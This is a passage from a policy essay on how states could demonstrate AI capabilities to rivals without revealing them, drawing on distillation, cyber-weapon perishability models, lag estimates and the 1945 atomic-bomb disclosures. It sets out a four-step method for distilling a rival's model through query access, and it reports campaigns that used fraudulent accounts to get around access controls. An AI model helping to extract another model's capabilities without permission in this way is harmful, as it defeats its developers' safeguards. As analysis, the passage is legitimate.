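No court enforces secrecy between rival states, so patents and confidentiality agreements are useless. Reputation does not help much either. A government that quietly repairs its networks after seeing a demonstration has not visibly broken any promise, and one important secret may be worth more to it than years of good relations.

A rival may also want to make the capability useless instead of acquiring it. A company that steals an idea has to learn enough to use it, whereas a government may need to know only which of its own systems are vulnerable so that it can fix them. A disclosure too sketchy to help a competing manufacturer could therefore be enough for a rival state. The disclosing state also has less to bargain with. An inventor and a buyer can both profit from the buyer's use of the idea, but a state that keeps its system has no such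 profit to share. The main gain it can split with its rival is what they save by not fighting.

But the state has a large advantage over the inventor, who loses his leverage once the buyer has the idea. After convincing a rival that its AI system works, the state still has the system and can use it if the rival goes back on its concessions. This threat enforces the deal in place of a court, provided that the disclosure has not made the system useless.

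The state may also be able to keep its method secret, as Holmes argued about naval weapons, and inventors can sometimes do the same. Anton and Yao mention sellers who demonstrate a prototype at a trade show but do not let buyers take it apart. Their 1994 model assumes that sellers cannot give such a demonstration, so its advice to reveal everything does not apply to a state that can.

Showing what a thing does can mislead a buyer and still help a competitor. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little fuel, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. Similarly, a rival that learns only that a model broke into a test network does not know whether the model could do the same against an alert defender. The rival will want more tests, and each one may reveal more. Even a flawless proof reveals that the feat is possible. Stephenson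 and colleagues argue that if the Manhattan Project had merely announced a controlled nuclear chain reaction, competing programmes could have avoided some dead ends.

Partial disclosure can still work between states if they have a substitute for the bond, and the risk of war may provide one. In the earlier worked example, war was worth 0.55 to an armed A and 0.35 to an unarmed one, not counting what A had spent on arms. If A demands an armed state's share and B refuses, the resulting war would be much worse for A if it was bluffing than if it was armed. No court has to impose this penalty, but it does little to deter bluffing if A can back down quietly, and strengthening it has the same drawback as mobilising troops.

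The threat to tell a competitor would work poorly between states. A state could threaten to give its system to the rival's enemy, but under the 1994 method it would first have to reveal everything to the rival. After the rival paid, no enforceable contract could stop the state from making the same threat again.

The sealed program could still judge a capability, but it could not carry out the exchange, because a chip that can release a design and a payment together cannot withdraw troops or hand over territory. States would also want the program to test the system and release a verdict while keeping the design secret, and the rival would keep that verdict even if the talks then failed. The billion-dollar estimate should not reassure states much, because it assumes that suppliers fear losing customers. A government that can force a chip company to cooperate has no such fear, and the secret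 would probably be worth far more than a billion dollars to it.

Neutral experts could judge the AI capabilities in the rival's place, as a venture capitalist judges an inventor's idea. They would have less reason than the rival to use what they learned, but both states would have to trust them, and they would have to keep the secret from the rival's spies.

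## What does a demonstration of AI give away?

To prove what its model can do, a developer may announce a result, publish a paper or chart, release some of the model's outputs, let outsiders query the model, or hand over the weights. Each option reveals more to a rival than the one before and reduces the chips, data, skilled staff and time the rival would need to match the model.

### The news alone

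A bare announcement reveals only that the feat is possible. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough makes others realise that they can do it too and put effort into copying it. But the rival still has to find a method and supply all the chips, data and staff. A rival that already expected success also learns little from the news.

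### Hints of method: o1 and R1

A paper or chart narrows the range of approaches a rival has to try. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using only limited public information.

A rival with such hints still needs staff who can work out the missing steps, and chips to test their guesses. Even a company that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still need trial and error despite what they learn from others.

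The best-known case of apparent replication began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI published test scores and said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. Its charts showed accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It also released a few complete chains of reasoning as examples. But it withheld the algorithm and the training data, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. One reason it gave for hiding the rest was competitive advantage.

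The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, and the finished R1, with its weights, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that it had trained its existing V3 model by rewarding correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program could check the answers. An experimental version learned to produce long chains of reasoning without first being given worked examples. For R1 itself, DeepSeek gave the model some examples first, partly to make the output easier to read.

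R1 came close to o1 on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of its admittedly speculative figure for o1. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did not fully match even the preview version of o1 on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

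The four months between o1 and R1 don't establish that OpenAI's announcement gave DeepSeek the idea. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it may already have been heading in the same direction. Several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of o1. They may have been imitating OpenAI, or their ordinary models may have become good enough by then for this kind of training to work.

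DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's outputs. It has said that it did not deliberately include them in the training data for R1's underlying model, although the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Isolating the announcement's effect would require knowing when DeepSeek would have finished R1 if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. Records of when DeepSeek assigned people and chips to the project would help, but outsiders don't have them.

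### Sample outputs

Published outputs show a rival what a good result looks like, but the rival still needs the means to train a capable model before it can produce more of them. Some outputs, however, are useful without a model. If a developer proves its system's ability by publishing a working attack on a piece of software, anyone can reuse the attack until the software's owner fixes the flaw.

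Publishing the fix is safer, but it can also reveal the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, to study Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### Query access and distillation

A rival that can send a model its own questions can collect outputs in bulk and use them for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The process has four main steps:

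1. The rival writes a large number of prompts that call for the skill it wants, often with a program that generates variations.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and stores the replies, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It discards bad replies, for instance by running the code in them or checking the answers to mathematical problems.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict each stored reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Each adjustment to the student's weights makes the teacher's next token more probable.

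The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, the rival needs a reasonably good starting model, the chips to train it and people who can choose useful prompts. It does not need the teacher's weights or any account of how the developer trained the teacher.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

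| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce the kind of training data that OpenAI had tried to withhold. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three laboratories based on internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence,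 and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek in February 2026 of distilling its models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation in a memo to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him as saying that mostly China-based actors used proxy accounts to "extract capabilities from American AI models". Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios thinks the distilled copies lack the full capabilities of American models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that he thought they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks. A commentary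 from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

### How much does distillation transfer?

The accusations concern how many outputs the laboratories took, not how much they gained from them. To assess the gain, Epoch AI looks at experiments in which smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (individual weights), scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics contest and 62.1 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 79.8 and 71.5. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 and 33.8 per cent.

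Based on this and other evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill. A model usually also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. R1 shows its full reasoning, so these experiments may overstate what a rival could get from a model that hides its reasoning.

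A short supervised demonstration is a poor way for a rival to copy a model's broad abilities. If a state lets a rival's engineers put 1,000 questions to its model and each reply runs to 5,000 tokens, the engineers leave with 5 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion, or 800 times as many, and thinks MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. A rival could still learn a great deal from a short session if it wants one narrow skill and already has a model that almost has it.

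A developer may also be able to keep a dangerous skill out of the outputs that rivals collect. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model, to train its Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests in which the British and American governments' AI institutes asked K3 and other models to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, gained full control in 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

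The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so anyone who distils Claude gets few examples of that skill. If so, a developer could publish a model's attack scores and sell access to its other abilities without passing on much of the attacking skill. But the tests can't show why Moonshot's K3 did badly, and Moonshot may have put less effort into this area. Rivals can also train such skills themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, because it considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws.

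All this assumes that the owner controls who can query the model. On a commercial service, people can get around that control with fraudulent accounts. Limiting access to a small group of approved users does not guarantee control either, since outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos.

### The weights

A rival that gets a model's weights gets nearly all of its capabilities. It can run the model without limits, remove the safeguards, train it further and look for weaknesses in private. The owner can't take the copy back. A demonstration doesn't require handing over the weights, but a rival that insists on running the tests on its own machines is in effect asking for them.

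A rival that copies a model still needs the chips to run it. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). The weights also come without the training data and code, so the rival may still be unable to build the model's successor.

### How long does a lead last?

How much a state loses by leaking a secret depends on how soon the rival would have caught up anyway. Several organisations have measured how far some models trail others. They mostly compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

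Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day of its study period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cyber operations. Britain's AI Security Institute covered only cyber tasks, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

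| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |

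How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the choice of test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI found the longer lag partly because it included tests that developers could not have seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

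The cyber estimates agree better with each other. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from four months earlier, and CAISI (2026) independently matched it to the same model. On longer attacks against simulated networks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like a model from seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened, though AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

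Epoch AI points out that laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. A government's real lead could therefore be longer than these published figures suggest.

A lag also reflects everything that helped a rival catch up. The rival may have distilled the leader's model, read its papers, hired its staff, bought more chips or made its own discoveries. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work and has been at it longer than almost anyone. Suppose a rival matches a new system six months after its owner demonstrates it. The measured lag is six months whether the rival would otherwise have needed a year or seven months, but the demonstration shortened the owner's lead by six months in the first case and by one month in the second.

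### Whom does secrecy delay?

Commey asks what a developer achieves by withholding a model's weights when some people are more likely than others to get an equivalent. In his model, well-resourced adversaries and ordinary defenders both try to build, steal, distil or download a substitute from another developer. Each group finds one at its own constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

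In Commey's illustration, adversaries find a substitute for the withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of secrecy, the probability of having a substitute is 61 per cent for adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. Releasing the weights at the start would have raised both figures to 100 per cent. Secrecy therefore holds back the defenders more than the adversaries, as it does whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

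There are still reasons for the developer not to release the weights. Opportunistic attackers with few other ways to get the capability would gain almost all of it, and nobody could recall the weights. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still strengthens the adversaries more because the model is five times as useful to them.

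A developer can instead give selected defenders the model first and release it publicly later. This helps only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At Commey's baseline rates, a representative defender manages this 70 per cent of the time with a one-year head start. With two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, the same formula gives about 9 per cent.

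The rates are assumptions, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured how long a well-resourced adversary needs. The lag estimates don't provide that measurement, because they compare release dates, not when a particular government or criminal group could start using a model. Each group's search is also independent in the model, but one open release, such as R1, can give everyone a substitute on the same day.

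This model could represent a demonstration as an increase in the rival's rate. If the rate rose from 0.95 to 1.25, the average wait would fall by about three months. A rival with good laboratories and plenty of chips already has a short wait, so a leak of outputs or weights would save it few months. A poorer state might save years, provided it could run the AI model at all. But Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the richer rival would gain more from a leaked training method.

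## Does showing a capability use it up, as with cyber weapons?

Copying an AI model takes a rival months or years, even with help from a leak. A rival can disarm a cyber weapon much faster, because it only has to fix the flaw the weapon exploits. Many writers on cyber conflict have therefore concluded that a state can use such weapons but cannot usefully show them. If AI capabilities worked the same way, a government would soon lose any capability it demonstrated.

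### How a cyber weapon stops working

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An exploit for a zero-day works even on machines with every update installed. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can release a patch that fixes it, and the exploit then fails on every patched machine.

Defending against a cyber weapon after it has been used takes some time. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the victim must first detect the attack, find the flaw, work out how to recognise the weapon's code, and then write and install a patch. Until the victim finishes, the attacker may be able to use the weapon again. A demonstration would save a rival much of this work, since the rival would know that an attack had happened and might have recorded it.

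The victim may also reuse the code. An exploit is easier to copy than a missile because, as Vice notes, people can pass it on instantly in a text file. The best-known example is EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency built to exploit a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other tools it had obtained from the agency. In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked people's files, demanded a ransom and disrupted many British hospitals. In June, NotPetya used the same exploit to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

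EternalBlue became public through a leak, so the case isn't evidence of what the United States could have gained by showing it deliberately. It does show how quickly other states can use an exposed weapon themselves. It also shows that a weapon can still work after a patch is released. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both succeeded after Microsoft had released its patch, because many owners had not installed it.

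### When is a perishable weapon worth using?

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the decision facing a state that owns such a weapon. Each year the state either uses it or saves it, and four quantities matter:

- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the weapon will still work next year if the state uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work next year if the state does not use it.
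- **The stakes** are what the state would gain by using it now. The state knows this year's stakes, but for later years it knows only how likely each level is.
- **The discount factor (w)** is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. The paper sets it at 0.9.

The state chooses a threshold T and uses the weapon whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let p be the probability that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G the average stakes when they do. The value of the weapon, V, then satisfies

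V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers years in which the state uses the weapon, gains G and may still have it afterwards. The rest covers years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the state uses the weapon in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average when it does. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the weapon is worth 5.77. A threshold of 2 gives 5.75 and a threshold of 4 gives 5.43, so the state should use the weapon only when the stakes are 3 or more. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of stealth.

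| Stealth | Value if T = 1 | Value if T = 2 | Value if T = 3 | Value if T = 4 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.50 | 11.90 | 10.71 | 8.93 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 7.61 | 7.75 | 7.50 | 6.76 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4.27 | 4.57 | 4.69 | 4.55 | 3 |

As stealth falls, the state should wait for higher stakes, but not much higher. Even if the state were certain to lose the weapon on first use, the best threshold under the formula would be only 3, because the weapon has a one-in-five chance of expiring each year anyway.

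Waiting is much more valuable when a few events matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and stealth is 0.1, the state should wait for 16 or 32 under the formula. It would then act in two years out of six on average, compared with four out of six when the stakes run from 1 to 6.

The model can also estimate how much a state loses by demonstrating an exploit. Suppose that showing the exploit is certain to destroy it. In the case with a stealth of 0.4, saving it for next year is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77, or 4.15, on a scale where the largest possible gain from an attack is 6. The state should show it only in return for concessions worth more than 4.15. If persistence were only 0.3 and stealth 0.15, saving it would be worth just 1.09, so a state loses little by showing an exploit that is about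 to expire.

The same reasoning applies outside software. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used up a long-lasting source of pressure on a modest dispute. Yet in 2025 Chinese restrictions on rare earths again put heavy pressure on the United States. Importers had known for fifteen years that they depended too heavily on China, but developing other sources was slow and expensive.

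### How long do secret flaws last?

The best-known data on the lifetimes of zero-days come from a RAND report of 2017, Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a private research group gave them access to 207 exploits that it had developed between 2002 and 2016. (The VEP is the American government's procedure for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws it has found.)

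The Intercept (2017) reports that the exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter a decade or more. The researchers found nothing that predicted which would last. Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs got fixed sooner than others.

If an exploit faces the same risk of expiring every year, these figures imply a persistence of 0.83 to 0.87, slightly above the 0.8 in the worked example. The owner of any single exploit would still have little idea how much longer it would work. The data also come from one group, whose choice of targets may differ from a government's.

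Secret flaws lasted this long partly because different people rarely found the same ones. Threatpost, summarising the RAND report, calls the odds of two people finding the same flaw slim. Axelrod and Iliev cite earlier work on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, where researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws over three years. The browsers had hundreds of flaws, and new versions kept adding more.

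These figures predate AI models that can search for flaws at scale. Anthropic's Mythos has since found many unknown flaws, which suggests that secret flaws will be discovered sooner, though how much sooner is unknown. Measuring the change would require a group with a large private stock of exploits to share its records, as the group in RAND's study did.

Axelrod and Iliev's model at least gives the direction of the effect. The more effort people put into finding flaws, the more likely they are to rediscover any given one, so persistence falls. If persistence fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and stealth remained half of persistence, the best threshold would drop from 3 to 1, and the owner should use the weapon at the first opportunity. That would be dangerous in a crisis, because both sides would have a reason to attack before their weapons expired. The owner would also lose less by showing the weapon,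 since saving it for next year would be worth 1.54 instead of 4.15.

### Why cyber threats are hard to make

A state can't easily win a concession by demonstrating a capability, because a rival that has repaired the exposed flaw no longer has to fear it. To coerce a rival, a state has to describe the harm it could do. War on the Rocks' *Swaggering in Cyberspace* describes, and disputes, the conventional view that this requirement makes cyber weapons nearly useless for coercion. If a state threatens the flood gates of a specific dam, the article explains, the target should respond by strengthening the dam's computers or disconnecting them from the internet. If the threat is vague, the target has little reason to believe it.

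Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyber conflict, calls the display of cyberattack capabilities "brandishing". *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (Libicki, 2013) examines whether it could help the United States deter attacks. Harris (2013) quotes his view that the most obvious way to prove skill is to break into a rival's network and leave "a calling card", hoping the news reaches the country's leaders. But getting into a system does not prove that one can make it fail. Libicki thought brandishing was unlikely to rescue a deterrent that was weak in other respects, such as the will to fight.

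*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) compares cyber weapons with nuclear ones. A state can display its missiles without making them much less effective, because no rival can reliably stop them. Cyber operations depend on undisclosed flaws and deception, so a rival that learns about an operation can often defeat it. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore think it is better to use cyber weapons than to threaten with them.

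Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a state secretly disabling part of a rival's nuclear command system. The rival may keep making threats because it believes its missiles will work, while the attacker knows they may not. This is the bargaining failure that Fearon described, and the attacker cannot correct the rival's mistake without giving up its advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that if the rival did find out, it might compromise instead of escalating.

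Libicki (2018) argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that, in the long run, a cyber threat is no greater than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level, including the cost of making systems less convenient to use. A rational country that feared the threat more than that would pay for better security. If the threat depends on one flaw, it is no greater than the cost of repairing that flaw.

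Libicki also argues that uncertainty weakens the threat. A state with impressive cyber weapons may have none that works against a particular target, and it can't be sure until it has broken in. Both sides may be unsure how long the victim would take to recover. Leaders who are considering aggression tend to be optimists, so they can tell themselves that the cyberattack will fail or do little damage.

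### What survives exposure?

How long a cyber weapon lasts depends on the kind of flaw, the route into the target and the skill of both sides, so the conventional view is too strong if it treats every weapon as a single flaw. An attacker who tricks employees into giving up their passwords, for example, doesn't need a flaw that the software's maker can patch. Baiardi and Sammartino argue in *Cyber Warfare* that the part of a weapon that does the damage is only one module in a larger system. The attacker can update that module and others after the target repairs the flaws they exploited.

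States have also let some of their operations become known. Participants in an American operation against the media arm of the Islamic State (ISIS) later described it to reporters. One recalled in Aspen Public Radio's account watching the login screens of ISIS members the team had selected in advance. An enemy that hears such a story learns that American operators reached its accounts, but does not necessarily learn of any flaw it could repair.

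In 2015 President Obama said publicly that the United States was "still the best at this" and could cause many countries significant problems if it went on the offensive. Rivals would have had little reason to believe this from a government with no record, but Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, had already become public, as had Edward Snowden's documents on American surveillance. According to Libicki, these disclosures made the American arsenal appear impressive. Stuxnet used four zero-days, which were of little further use once others had found and patched them, but its exposure left the impression that its builders could build more.

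It is less clear that this reputation helped the United States. Libicki thinks Iran almost certainly retaliated for Stuxnet with attacks that overloaded the websites of American banks. Iran believed the United States had the capability, but that did not deter it from responding. In theory, a vague display can still work. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, model a defender that cannot always tell who attacked it, and find cases in which it deters attackers by sending imprecise signals about its ability to retaliate.

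### One exploit, or a system that finds them

Replaceable parts matter much more when a state has an AI system that finds new flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has one exploit with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.1, and that showing it is as risky as using it. The state also has a model with a 75 per cent chance of finding another way into the same network within a year if the exploit stops working. The table gives the state's chance of having a way in next year.

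| What the state has | If it keeps the exploit secret | If it shows the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit alone | 80% | 10% |
| The exploit and the model | 95% | 78% |
| The exploit and the model, but the rival improves its security after a demonstration | 95% | 33% |

A state that has only the exploit loses almost all of its capability by showing it, while a state that also has the model loses much less. But the demonstration also makes the model less useful if it alarms the rival into securing its whole network. The bottom row covers this case, with the model's chance of finding a replacement exploit assumed to fall from 75 to 25 per cent.

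One exposed operation can draw attention to a whole class of weaknesses. Axelrod and Iliev note that Stuxnet led operators of critical infrastructure, in the United States and elsewhere, to take attacks on industrial control systems seriously. A rival that has watched an AI system break into one network could respond similarly by rewriting old programs in safer languages, dividing its networks into isolated parts and retiring equipment that it cannot patch.

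All this would cost far more than repairing one flaw, so by Libicki's reasoning a system that keeps finding flaws is a more serious threat than any single exploit. The rival could also disconnect a threatened network, but Libicki notes that disconnecting becomes more disruptive every year as countries rely more on digital systems.

A rival with a similar AI model could find the flaws in its own software first. How much this helps depends on how many flaws the attacker's model has found and how similar the two models are. Suppose the attacker has 20 ways into a network, and the defender has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one remains open is still 88 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if the defender's chance rises to 99 per cent for each flaw.

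If both sides used nearly the same model, their chances of finding a given flaw would not be independent, because the model would tend to look in the same places. The low rates of rediscovery among human researchers may therefore be a poor guide to AI. A defender can also search its own source code, which the attacker may not have. But it then has to install the patches, which can take a long time on military equipment that has to keep running.

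A rival that copied the attacker's model could also use it to repair its own networks. If governments catch up as quickly as open models have on cyber tasks, a state's lead in finding flaws might last only months. By comparison, the exploits in RAND's data lasted years on average. The ability to find flaws may survive a demonstration better than any one exploit, but it may lose its value sooner if rivals catch up on their own.

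The comparison with cyber weapons fits best when a state's advantage depends on one weakness that the rival could remove if it learned of it, such as a particular flaw or hidden access to a military network. It fits poorly when AI makes a state better at designing drones or planning supply routes, because the rival has no single fault to repair. The main danger of disclosure is then that the rival will copy the method.

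Even in hacking, AI helps a state replace lost exploits more than it helps it make specific threats. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict the results, secrecy rules complicated their work, and they had too few experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. A rival may therefore accept that a model can break into well-defended networks and still doubt that it could shut down a particular air defence system for long enough to matter. An attack on the real system would remove much of that doubt, but it would also show the rival what to repair.

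## How have states shown secret weapons and kept their designs?

Governments have several times shown a rival a weapon while trying to keep its design secret. The United States did this with the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft, and it once planned to fake the success of a missile-defence test. North Korea showed its nuclear programme to an American scientist who could report back to Washington.

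### The atomic bomb, 1945–46

The Franck Report, written by a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory in June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, urged the American government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed first exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The scientists thought secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic principles. They also feared that a surprise attack would make other countries less willing to trust the United States when it proposed a treaty to control such weapons.

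Four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, considered alternatives to a surprise attack for the committee that advised the president on the bomb. They reported that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. Officials worried that the bomb might fail during a demonstration, or that Japan might move prisoners of war into the announced area. An explosion over empty ground might not impress Japanese leaders, who had already seen conventional raids burn down whole cities. A demonstration would also use up much of the United States' very small stock of bombs.

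At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, eight days after the first test, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic. Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Churchill, who was watching, felt sure that Stalin had not understood. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, and other spies had already sent Moscow detailed information about the bomb. Marshal Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin spoke that evening of telling the head of the Soviet atomic project to hurry.

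The United States then used the bomb on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which left no doubt that it worked. On 12 August, six days after Hiroshima, the government published an account of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report followed a written rule about what it could include. Each item had to help readers understand the project or help American scientists in their work. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

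- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
- A small group in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible, so the rule was based on what a good physicist could deduce from that. Smyth explained the physics and described several ways of producing uranium and plutonium for bombs. He left out implosion, which means squeezing a ball of plutonium until it explodes, and most of the chemistry and engineering. The book could still save a foreign programme some trouble, because it named production methods that had worked. A Russian translation appeared within months.

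In July 1946 the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, among a fleet of old warships. The navy mainly wanted to learn how ships would survive an atomic attack, but the government also invited foreign observers, including two from the Soviet Union. They could see the explosions and the damaged fleet but not the inside of a bomb. The first bomb missed its aiming point by several hundred metres and sank only five ships. One of the Soviet observers reportedly told an American scientist that the tests were meant to frighten his country but had not.

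Stalin believed the bomb worked, but he made no obvious concession because of it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The first one, a close copy of the American plutonium design, exploded on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 was more likely.

Because Soviet scientists had both Smyth's book and stolen documents, the case can't show how well Smyth's rule protected the design. It is better evidence of how long a rival needs to build a weapon once it has the design. Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact by the summer of 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to find enough uranium, build a reactor and produce the plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, so the full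 design may have saved it only two or three years.

### Stealth aircraft, 1980–88

A stealth aircraft's shape and coating make it very hard to detect by radar. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study for an American defence research institute, is the fullest discussion of when to reveal such a secret. It presents stealth as a good example of concealing a capability and then revealing it for strategic advantage, although the events it describes fit that pattern less neatly than this suggests.

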